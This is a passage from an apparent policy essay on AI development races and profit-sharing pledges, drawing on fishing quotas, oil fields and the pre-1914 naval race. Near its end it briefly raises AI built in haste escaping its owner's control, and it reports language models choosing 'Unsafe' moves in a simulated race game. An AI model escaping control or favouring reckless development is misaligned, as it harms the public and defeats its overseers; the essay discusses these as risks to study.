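The model treats a disaster as equally ruinous for every company. Companies that expect to survive one will take more risk. Suppose a disaster leaves each company in the worked example with a quarter of the value of winning. The leader's safety is then 0.30 without a clause, and pledging half the windfall raises it to 0.52, compared with 0.72 when a disaster ruins every company. Disasters that mainly harm the public would weaken the clause in this way, unless governments responded by shutting down the whole industry.

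Companies in the model also choose only how careful to be, whereas those in Gan's model of three racing companies can spend more to become more capable. In the Tullock contest, a smaller prize gap reduces spending too, so the model may leave out one of the clause's benefits. But the model also fixes the number of competitors. In the standard case, pledging half the windfall at a donation enmity of 0.2 cuts the average risk of disaster from 23% to 13%. If three more companies then join the race, the risk rises to 29% even though all five have signed, which is higher than the 23% for two companies without the clause.

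Getting everyone to sign is also a problem. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to worry about being the only one to give its money away. But a single refusal, perhaps by a company in another country, stops the whole scheme. Judging by their payoffs, this rule may be stricter than necessary. If only the leader in the worked example signs, the laggard still has less to fear from losing. Safety rises to 0.57, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51. This works only if the pledge doesn't slow the leader down, but investors may well put less money into a company that has promised away half its future profits. O'Keefe's team therefore wanted a clause that left signatories able to compete with companies that had not signed.

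The most doubtful assumption is that the winner pays, since the clause doesn't by itself remove the commitment problem. If both companies see only an even chance that the winner will pay, pledging 50% works like pledging 25%, and safety reaches only 0.51. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They answer that companies will look for ways to make the clause believable because they have so much to gain from it, but this motive doesn't show that such a way exists. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe's team are more cautious. They expect careful drafting to close some loopholes, but doubt that the clause alone could stop a company from deliberately breaking its word.

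The model also assumes the prize can be divided like money, so that giving away half of it removes half of what a rival dislikes about losing. If half of the enmity in the example comes from fear of the winner's power, which donations don't reduce, the 50% pledge raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.48. This limitation matters most for governments, but it could also apply to a company that believes its rival would use advanced AI badly.

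### What developers have promised

No developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause as of December 2026. The Future of Humanity Institute planned to promote the idea in 2020 with OpenAI, which also helped fund the report, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society. The leading companies have made other promises, some of which resemble parts of the clause.

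Going beyond sharing the prize, OpenAI pledged in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. In the race model's terms, the pledge would bring OpenAI's enmity toward a sufficiently responsible rival close to zero, because OpenAI would treat that rival's victory as its own. It would also leave one fewer team in the race, and Armstrong and colleagues considered mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of competitors.

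But a rival could not rely on the pledge, because OpenAI would decide which projects shared its values and how close they were to success, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new statement of the company's principles that omitted the pledge. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says only that OpenAI expects to sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) noted the omission and described OpenAI as in major competition with several rivals, including Anthropic. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise.

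OpenAI's cap on investor returns was closer to a windfall clause. In 2019, the company began raising money from investors whose returns were capped at a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the first round. Anything beyond the caps would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. OpenAI had in effect promised away 100% of its profits above the caps, twice the top rate in O'Keefe's brackets. But the caps were very high, and the money would have gone to an organization that OpenAI's own board ran. The arrangement gave rivals no say over the spending and little reason to feel better about losing the race.

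The cap ended before it could matter, when OpenAI's 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company. Altman said that year that the cap made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If so, competition led OpenAI to abandon its promise to share profits before the promise could reduce racing. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

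Another promise tied to success ended in April 2026. For years, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's changing wording until it appeared to lapse. Like the cap, the clause would have cost an investor a great deal only if AI succeeded spectacularly, and the two companies were free to renegotiate it before that happened. A windfall clause could be renegotiated in the same way if the distributors who could object were weak or friendly to the company.

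The nearest thing to a windfall clause at the end of 2026 is a fund that Anthropic announced in October, shortly before its planned stock market listing. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. A tenfold increase in value could bring the total to 15% if each rise is measured from the previous one, or 41% if each is measured from the original baseline. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

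Like O'Keefe's brackets, the fund would take a larger share as Anthropic grew. Committing shares may be easier than promising cash decades ahead, because the fund holds its stake before the windfall arrives. But only the first 5% is a firm commitment, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it has no contract with an independent distributor. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who sees "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now". Anthropic's main example of how it might use the money is helping workers harmed by AI, which was also the first aim of the original windfall clause. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't ask other developers to do anything or offer them a reward for slowing down.

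## What happens when a prize is divided: laboratory contests, fisheries and oil fields

No developer has adopted a windfall clause, so its effect on a real AI race is untested. But people have divided prizes in other competitions. Economists have compared single-winner contests with contests that split the prize, and regulators have given fishing crews guaranteed shares of a catch they used to race for. Oil companies with access to the same reservoir have tried to negotiate shares among themselves, often without success.

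### Students competing for 100 francs

In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had 144 Purdue University undergraduates compete in pairs for a prize of 100 "francs", worth $2.50. Each student chose an effort between 0 and 100 and paid that number squared, divided by 100, in francs. An effort of 50 therefore cost 25 francs, and an effort of 100 cost 100 francs, as much as the prize was worth. The computer then multiplied each effort by a random number to represent luck. This number was between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the other half.

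Every student played 20 rounds under each of three rules, with a new random opponent each round. In the tournament, the better performer won the whole prize. In the lottery, one student still won the whole prize, but each student's chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's combined performance. Under the proportional rule, the two students split the prize according to those shares.

| Rule | Role of luck | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Average cost of effort |
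|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Small | 70.7 | 62.4 | 43.3 |
| Tournament | Large | 50.0 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Lottery | Small | 34.6 | 51.3 | 30.3 |
| Lottery | Large | 31.1 | 46.1 | 24.2 |
| Proportional | Small | 34.6 | 45.2 | 22.9 |
| Proportional | Large | 31.1 | 42.4 | 21.1 |

Compared with the tournament, the proportional rule cut spending by 47% when luck played a small part and by 28% when it played a large one. But the lottery, which still gave everything to one person, produced nearly two thirds of each reduction. Spending fell mainly because a slight edge no longer decided the whole prize. In Gan's model of three AI companies, this corresponds to a lower *κ*, the measure of how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Sharing profits does not change *κ*.

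The remaining third came from dividing the prize. In theory, this should have no effect, because a little more effort adds as much to a student's expected winnings in the lottery as under the proportional rule. But the students spent 13% to 24% less when they split the prize, seemingly in part because people enjoy winning. When Cason and colleagues offered a prize of zero francs, 58% of the students still paid something to win it. Those who paid more also tended to put more effort into the contests for money, especially the lottery. An AI executive who wants to be first for its own sake would have the same motive, and a guaranteed income would do little to satisfy it.

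A proportional split also differs from most proposals for sharing AI's gains because it rewards every extra bit of effort with a bigger share. A guaranteed payment to the loser reduces the reward for effort, so it should slow a contest more, as it did in the earlier example of two rivals who set aside 60 of their 100 and competed for the rest. An experiment in a Purdue dissertation, *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests*, is closer to this case. A single grand prize drew the most effort, and when the experimenter divided the money into several prizes, equal prizes drew less effort than unequal ones. Participants therefore responded to the gap between prizes roughly as the theory predicts.

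These results take the number of competitors as given. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, let people decide whether to compete, and proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize. Weaker contestants were less discouraged by strong rivals, and stronger contestants performed just as well. This result is good for a charity that sponsors an innovation prize, but it is a warning for an AI race, because entry also rose in the model of the windfall clause, where three extra companies more than cancelled the clause's safety benefit.

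### An AI race played by people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added the risk of an accident, which those contests lacked. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment, playing in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

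The unsafe choice also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

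The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no setback and kept the points from each round.

These payoffs can trap both players in unsafe play, even though both would earn more by playing safe. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a safe rival expects only 49. But against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a safe player loses the race and earns about 5, while a player who copies the rival expects 27. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, copying is worth about 7, so a player still does better to accept a 90% chance of losing everything than to play safe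 and lose the race.

Giving the loser part of the prize could remove the trap. If the loser received 22 of the 100 points, always choosing Safe would beat always choosing Unsafe at 60% risk, whatever the rival did. But this works only if the loser still gets paid when the winner suffers a setback. If the setback destroyed the loser's share too, Safe would do slightly worse than Unsafe against a reckless rival, even with an equal split. An AI catastrophe would probably destroy both shares. At 10% risk, no division of the prize would be enough, because Unsafe earns so much more in each round.

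Nobody has tested this version on people. Fernández Domingos and Han gave the whole prize to the winner in every group and varied only the maximum risk, so their results are at best indirect evidence about sharing. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no such difference. Players' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

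The best predictor of a player's choice was the other player's choice in the previous round. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it. If developers copy each other in this way, persuading one to take more care might make others more careful too. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

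The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. The effect appears when both players chose Safe in the previous round, but it is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

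*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from the same game played by seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model also behaved much more uniformly than the human players did. Describing the company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

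Given these results, it seems unwise to use models in place of people, although doing so would let researchers test dozens of ways to divide the prize in an afternoon. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues, too, left the prize rule unchanged.

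### Guaranteed shares of a catch

The best evidence that guaranteed shares slow a real race comes from fishing. Under the traditional system, a regulator limits the year's total catch and closes the season once the fleet reaches the limit. No boat has a guaranteed share, so each crew tries to land as much as it can before the others reach the limit. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, point out that a catch limit can leave fish for the future but does nothing about the incentive to race, and can even make racing worse. Crews overspend on boats and engines and take more risks at sea. They also land so many fish at once that much of the catch is frozen or canned and sells for less. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, the West Coast sablefish season lasted nine days in 1994.

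Catch shares keep the total limit but divide it in advance. *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* describes how this works for tilefish in the Gulf of Mexico. Someone who owns 1% of the quota may catch 1% of that year's limit, or lease the right to another boat. With a limit of 500,000 pounds, that would be 5,000 pounds, whether the crew lands them in March or October. Arriving first no longer brings a bigger catch, so a crew can wait for calm weather or a good price.

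Economists had believed for decades that catch shares would end the race to fish, but few had tested this beyond single fisheries. In a 2017 study in *Nature*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith examined 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares. They matched each with a similar fishery that had not switched at the same time, then compared how the spread of the catch over the season changed in the two. Influences that affected both, such as fuel prices, should largely cancel out.

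After the switch to catch shares, crews took about a month longer to land 80% of the year's catch, Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*. The comparison would have been unreliable if boats had moved from one fishery of a pair to the other. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues argue in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, a follow-up on the same 39 fisheries, that distance and limits on entry made this unlikely. The sample leaves out some important fisheries, including Alaskan pollock, for which the economists lacked monthly figures.

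There were also exceptions to the average. Some fisheries already had rules that spread out the season, so catch shares could do little more to slow fishing. In a handful, the season became shorter. These tended to be fisheries for cheaper species that crews caught alongside more valuable ones, and the economists suspect that crews hurried through the cheap fish to leave more time for the expensive ones. Similarly, if AI developers shared the profits from consumer products but still competed for military contracts, they might shift their effort to the contracts.

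For AI, the more important question is whether people took fewer risks. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, studied the West Coast sablefish fishery, where the season grew to seven months under catch shares. They combined fishing records with weather data and found that the rate at which crews set out on high-wind days fell by 79%. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered* adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87%. The second figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other safety improvements may account for part of the drop. The first is direct evidence that crews took fewer risks. They already knew that storms were dangerous, and they mostly stopped sailing into them once they could wait without losing fish.

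Slowing down sometimes also made the catch worth more. In British Columbia, the share of halibut that wholesalers sold fresh rose from 42% to 94%, and the price that boats received rose by 22% to 34%. But Birkenbach and colleagues found mixed evidence when they compared prices in their 39 fisheries with a global index and with other American fisheries, and some prices fell. Crews used their new freedom to cut costs in some fisheries and to raise revenue in others.

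All of these fisheries limited the total catch and divided it into shares. In fisheries that had a limit but no shares, fishers raced. The evidence therefore shows what happens when a regulator adds guaranteed shares to a catch limit. It can't show that shares would work without a limit. Most proposals for sharing AI's gains offer developers a share of the proceeds but don't limit how fast they may go.

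### Oil fields and the trouble with agreeing on shares

A fisheries regulator can impose the shares, but owners of American oil fields have usually had to agree on them, which has proved hard.

Oil lies under pressure in porous rock, and one reservoir often extends under land with many owners. Under American law, oil traditionally belonged to whoever brought it to the surface. Oil flows toward wells, where the pressure is lower, so owners who wait lose oil to neighbours who pump quickly. Each owner therefore drills more wells than the field needs and pumps them hard. This wastes money and uses up the natural pressure that pushes oil out of the rock, leaving oil underground that slower pumping would have recovered.

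The solution is unitization, in which a single operator runs the whole field and each owner receives a fixed percentage of the proceeds and pays a fixed percentage of the costs. An owner with 30% of the unit gets 30% of the proceeds wherever the wells are. Pumping faster can't raise that percentage, so every owner wants to make the whole field as valuable as possible.

The percentages have to cover everything of value, however. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, some companies held large shares of the oil and others large shares of the gas, and they spent years disputing how to use the gas. A deal that divided AI's profits but not the military strength AI brings would leave a similar conflict.

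Few owners adopted unitization readily, even though it makes a field more valuable in total. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, found that units covering whole fields produced only 20% of the oil in Texas and 38% in Oklahoma as late as 1975. In *Oil Field Unitization* (1985), they traced the failures to disagreement over what each owner's land was worth. Talks took four to nine years in the seven units they examined closely. In five of the seven, some owners dropped out, and the final unit covered less land than first discussed.

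Suppose a field with two owners would yield 100 million barrels if they ran it as a unit and 85 million if they raced. The first owner knows from private drilling data that it would get 60 million barrels in a race. The second has seen only public records, which suggest an even split, so it expects 42.5 million. Neither will accept less from the unit than it expects from racing, so together they demand at least 102.5 million barrels, more than the unit would yield. The second owner would actually get only 25 million by racing, so a split of 65 to 35 would make both better off. The first owner can say this, but it would say the same if its land were poor, and the second has no good way to tell the difference.

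Owners could agree fairly easily on what they could all measure, such as acreage, the number of wells and past production, but they fought over how much oil remained, which mattered most. Owners of unusually good land held out because any formula built on public measures would undervalue it. They could also gain by staying outside a unit, because slower pumping next door would let oil drift toward their wells.

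Wiggins and Libecap found two periods when agreement came more easily. Before much drilling, the owners all knew equally little about the field, so none had private knowledge to protect. Late in a field's life, long production records showed everyone its value, but by then the race had already done much of its damage. Wyoming illustrates the advantage of agreeing early. Much of the state's oil lay under federal land, where the government encouraged companies to form units before production began. In 1975, whole-field units produced more than 80% of Wyoming's oil.

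Law can also overcome holdouts. Oklahoma allows owners of 63% of a field to force the rest into a unit. Texas has no such law, so a few owners can prolong a race that nearly everyone else wants to stop.

### Applying these lessons to AI

Like oil companies, AI developers know far more about their own position than their rivals do. Each knows its own unreleased models, research results and plans, and would have reason to exaggerate its lead in talks over shares. By Wiggins and Libecap's reasoning, developers would find it easiest to agree while all of them were still unsure who was ahead. Bova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a model in which companies can gain from signing a windfall clause before they know their own position. That moment may already have passed for companies that believe they lead. Waiting until the leader is obvious to everyone would make the facts easier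 to agree on, but the leader would then have much less need to make a deal.

The fishing results depend on a regulator that can weigh each boat's catch, punish cheating and turn away boats that have no quota. A government could do something similar with its own AI companies. The nearest equivalent to a catch share might be a national limit on the computing power used to train new models, with a fixed percentage for each company. No authority could impose such a system on both the United States and China. They would have to negotiate like the owners of a Texas oil field, but without a court to enforce the agreement.

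AI's gains are also harder to measure than fish or oil, because nobody knows how large the gains will be or when they will arrive. Officials could count chips, but better algorithms let a developer do more with the same number, so holding each developer to a set share of computing power wouldn't keep its share of progress constant.

The biggest difference between halibut fishing and AI development is that the first developer to reach AGI might gain power over its rivals as well as profit, including the power to stop paying them. The first boat to land its halibut gains no power over the others, and next year each crew still owns the same share of the quota. A guaranteed share of AI's profits therefore removes only part of what a developer could gain by hurrying, while a guaranteed share of the catch removes almost everything a crew could gain.

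A real AI race also differs from fishing and the AI-race game in who bears the risk. A storm mainly threatens the crew that sails into it, so sablefish crews had good reason to stay in port once their share of the catch was guaranteed. In the game, a setback harms only the player who suffers it. In a real AI race, one developer's accident could harm others even if every developer had a guaranteed share, so guaranteed shares alone wouldn't make developers as careful as the fishing crews became.

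## The Anglo-German naval race: rivals who prospered from each other's trade

Fishing crews answer to a regulator, but the great powers have no authority above them to allocate shares. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany made each other richer through trade without such an authority. They still raced to build battleships from about 1898, and they went to war in 1914.

### Customers, bankers and business partners

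In 1913, Britain bought £80.4 million of goods from Germany and sold it £40.6 million, according to Siak's *Germanophilism in Britain* (1997), a London School of Economics thesis. Germany was Britain's second-largest supplier, after the United States, and its second-largest customer, after India. Britain took 14.2% of Germany's exports, while Germany's ally Austria-Hungary took 10.9%, based on the figures in Keynes's *The economic consequences of the peace*.

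The ties went well beyond goods. A director of the Bank of England estimated in 1911 that between a fifth and a quarter of London's acceptance business, in which banks guarantee traders' debts, involved Germany. British firms insured German ships, and German factories made most of the dye for the British army's khaki uniforms. Even two arms makers, Vickers of Britain and Deutsche Waffen of Germany, divided the world market for Maxim machine guns between them in 1911. They signed a further agreement on 10 June 1914, eight weeks before their countries were at war.

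Germany's trade was growing faster than Britain's. Between 1880 and 1913, Germany's share of world trade rose from 10% to 13%, while Britain's fell from 23% to 17%. Realists expect this kind of relative loss to cause trouble, and it did cause some. Joseph Chamberlain led a campaign for tariffs against German and other imports, but his side lost the 1906 election, and an economic boom had largely quieted the issue by 1914. The trade dispute was therefore fading while the naval one got worse. From 1908 to 1913, the tensest years of the race, Germany's sales of manufactured goods to Britain rose by 53%.

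### Four ships a year

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, wanted a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. Strategists of the time commonly thought that a fleet of that size had an even chance in battle. Tirpitz hoped it would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal world power. Germany's parliament passed the first navy law in 1898. The programme cost 58 million marks a year, or about £2.8 million, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. A second law in 1900 roughly doubled the planned fleet.

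Trade gave both countries a reason to want a strong navy. By 1900, Britain got 58% of its calories from overseas, so a hostile fleet that controlled the surrounding seas could starve it. No share of Germany's prosperity would have made up for that. German leaders saw that much of their country's trade crossed waters the Royal Navy could close.

In February 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that a leading reference book rated as equal to two or three older ones. *Dreadnought* also reduced the value of the older ships, in which Britain had its largest lead. Germany responded with a law that provided for three large ships a year, and in 1908 it raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. A few months before that increase, the British Admiralty had proposed slowing its own construction. In 1909, rumours that Germany was secretly building even faster set off a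 panic in Britain, and the government ordered a huge building programme and raised taxes to help pay for it.

When war broke out, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required. The encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) concludes that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it started, and that clear-headed observers in both countries knew it.

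### What each side asked for in 1912

The two governments tried several times to negotiate a limit. Successive German chancellors and most German diplomats wanted one, but Tirpitz had enough influence to block it. People who profited from peace helped bring about the most serious attempt. *Doomed to failure* (Röhl, 2014) traces the German initiative to Albert Ballin, director of the Hamburg shipping line Hapag. His counterpart in London was Ernest Cassel, a German-born banker. In February 1912, Richard Haldane, Britain's war minister, went to Berlin to meet the Kaiser, Tirpitz and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg.

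Britain wanted Germany to build far fewer ships, so that Britain could keep its naval superiority at a lower cost. Germany wanted support for acquiring more colonies and, above all, a promise that Britain would stay out of a future European war. A German newspaper published Germany's first draft in 1915, and a cable on Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, summarizes it. The draft required "at least a benevolent neutrality" whenever either country was at war. It made no exception for a war Germany started, so Britain would have had to stand aside if Germany attacked France. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had warned in 1909 that German domination of Europe would mean war. He offered only a promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

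That wasn't enough for Germany to give up its ships, and a new German navy law that year ended any real hope of a deal. According to 1914-1918-online, later proposals for a "naval holiday" (a pause in building) were mostly propaganda.

The talks failed over power, and each side had some reason to refuse. If Britain had stayed neutral while Germany defeated France, Germany could then have built whatever fleet it liked, and Britain would have had no strong ally left to help it object. This is another example of Fearon's commitment problem. Germany would have given up its means of pressuring Britain in return for a promise that Britain might break in a crisis. Trade could not serve as an inducement because both countries already had it and expected to keep it with or without an agreement.

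### Why Germany eased off

Germany slowed its naval buildup after 1912, mainly because it was short of money and worried about its land borders. Its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow had come to doubt that the country could afford both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe, and he resigned in 1909 after failing to get new taxes through parliament. Britain could raise money much more easily. Germany also had France and Russia on either side, and a growing number of Germans argued that the army should come first.

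Trade had grown throughout the race, so it can't explain the timing. Germany moved resources from the naval race, which it was losing, to another contest it thought it might still win, so it did not become less militarized overall.

Finance did restrain Germany once. In 1911, during a confrontation with France over Morocco, French lenders pulled short-term loans out of Berlin. The stock exchange fell sharply, and German financiers pressed for calm. The government backed down, though *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) also cites the weakness of the German navy as a reason. But Germany then enlarged its army, partly in response to this setback, according to journalist Duncan Weldon's review in Engelsberg Ideas, *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*

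*The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (Mulligan, 2026) argues that economic ties helped keep the great powers at peace for four decades, but that Britain and France were better at using those ties to get their way. Between 1911 and 1914, leaders in Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia turned to military force to make up for their countries' economic weakness. British planners were also studying how to wreck the German economy through blockade and financial pressure. Germany's economic dependence had made it cautious in 1911, but it also gave Germany a reason to arm.

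### Norman Angell and the profits of conquest

At the height of the race, the British journalist Norman Angell made the best-known case that it was pointless. In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1909) argued that conquest no longer made the conqueror richer. Modern wealth depended on credit and contracts, so an invader who tried to seize it would destroy it. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would spread to Berlin, because German merchants relied on London for credit, and Germany would lose more than the gold was worth. Annexing a rich province would do little for ordinary Germans either, since its inhabitants would still own their farms and factories.

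Angell argued that the profits of war were an illusion, and he thought governments might well fight for them by mistake. People often remember him instead as saying that war had become impossible. In *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912), he quoted a critic who mocked the idea that the danger of war had "become an illusion". He did not ask Britain to disarm while its rivals still believed in conquest. The First World War was ruinous even for the winners, which supports his argument more than it refutes it.

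The weakness of Angell's argument is that it mostly addresses greed. It might dissuade someone who builds battleships to get rich, but British ministers built them because they feared starvation and German control of the Continent. Showing them that Germany would lose money by attacking could reassure them only if they trusted German leaders to see it too.

### Does trade prevent war?

Political scientists have often treated 1914 as proof that trade doesn't keep the peace. Gartzke and Lupu object that one war can't settle the question, because looking only at that war leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Between 1871 and 1913, Britain, France, Germany and Russia came close to war several times, including over Sudan in 1898 and Morocco in 1905 and 1911, and each time one side backed down. In south-eastern Europe, where countries traded much less with each other, disputes repeatedly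 led to fighting. The war of 1914 began there, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose trade with each other had collapsed after Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock in 1906.

Alliances then drew in the countries with more to lose. In 1913, Germany accounted for 45% of Russia's trade, but Germany had tied itself so closely to Austria-Hungary, and Russia to Serbia, that neither could easily retreat. Gartzke and Lupu suggest that trade may have contributed to these ties, because everyone knew a war would badly hurt both countries, so each needed firmer commitments to make its threats believable. They acknowledge that they cannot prove trade kept the earlier peace. Their explanation also implies that states may take greater risks to show that trade won't hold them back, which makes trade a less reassuring safeguard.

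Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, in *Investing in the Peace* (2001), attribute more of the effect to financial and monetary ties. On their account, economic ties help partly by making threats more informative. A government risks little by bluffing with words, but if it keeps up a threat while investors flee, it shows that it is serious, and its opponent can offer a compromise before anyone fights.

Katherine Barbieri reached the opposite conclusion in a 1996 study of the years 1870 to 1938, which found that closer trade ties went with more conflict. Much of the dispute is about measurement. Barbieri measured the trade between two countries as a share of each one's total trade, while her critics John Oneal and Bruce Russett measured it as a share of national income. In 1913, Germany accounted for 37% of Austria-Hungary's trade but only 10% of Britain's. As a share of national income, however, trade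 with Germany was nearly as large for Britain (5%) as for Austria-Hungary (roughly 6%), because Austria-Hungary traded little overall.

Before the war, Germany sent a shrinking share of its exports to its future enemies but bought a slightly growing share of its imports from them. Econbrowser's *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (2024) shows that the countries that became its main enemies, together with the rest of the British Empire, took 48.1% of its exports in 1900 and 38.0% in 1911. They supplied 42.1% of its imports in 1900 and 43.7% in 1911.

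Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because firms avoid trading with countries they expect their own to fight. One statistical study that Gartzke and Lupu review found that conflict affects trade more than trade affects conflict. Another found no relationship between the two after accounting for geography and for links between disputes. Trade may also continue during a war. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (Grinberg, 2021) finds that states often have good reasons to keep trading with an enemy, especially when their economies are closely linked. If leaders expect this, the fear of losing trade deters them less.

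Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that leaders care less about how much they trade now than about whether they will be able to trade later. Suppose a country gains 10 a year while trade with a rival stays open, but would lose 20 a year if the rival cut it off after its industries had come to rely on that trade. If it sees a 90% chance that trade will stay open, the relationship is worth 7 a year on average. At 50%, it is worth −5. If the country were twice as dependent, these figures would be 14 and −10. Heavy dependence therefore gives a country more reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but more reason to fight for secure supplies if it fears being cut off.

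Copeland's theory fits Germany's fear of a British blockade. It also departs less from older theories than it may seem, because only future trade can give anyone a reason to avoid war. A reviewer for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, agrees that economic issues are central to world politics but has doubts about both the theory and Copeland's choice of evidence.

### Gains that racing doesn't put at risk

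Even if trade did help prevent war for forty years, it didn't slow the building of battleships, probably because building them didn't threaten that trade the way war did. An AI developer or government that speeds up would likewise keep its share of the gains, unless someone had made that share depend on its pace. Enforcing that condition would require a way to check the pace, and Britain and Germany misjudged each other in 1909 even though battleships take years to build in large, visible shipyards.

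The people who gain from cooperation also need some control over the race to restrain it. On 1 August 1914, three days before Britain entered the war, London's bankers still opposed joining it, but they did not make the decision. Shared AI profits might similarly create investors and customers who have good reasons to want restraint but little say over military programmes.

Copeland's argument suggests that how a country receives its gains also matters. A government that expects a rival to cut off its access to chips or data centres may race harder to build its own. Angell's argument may also be weaker for AI than for banking. An invader could not run London's credit system by force, but a state that captured automated factories and the AI to run them might need much less cooperation from the people it conquered.

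AI rivals have one reason to slow down that Britain and Germany lacked, which is that AI built in a hurry might escape its owner's control and ruin the country that built it. A large battle fleet was expensive, but it could not do that. However, Angell could show his readers trade and banking that already existed, whereas AI leaders would have to act on forecasts of both the gains and the danger.

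## Nuclear technology offered in exchange for restraint

In 1945, the United States had the knowledge and materials needed to release atomic energy, which its rival lacked. This gave it something to offer, unlike Britain and Germany before 1914. Over the next four decades, it offered several times to share this or other technology, hoping to slow the spread of nuclear weapons or the race to build more of them.

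### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, a panel of State Department advisers looked for a way to prevent a nuclear arms race. Its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) sorts nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. The panel, which followed the lead of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run the dangerous ones everywhere. Countries could still do the safe work, such as medical research, under licence. Any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for.

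Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the idea to the United Nations that June in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and tell the Authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy. In return, every other country would give up building bombs and let the Authority control its uranium and run any dangerous plants on its soil. Violators would face punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The advisers had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

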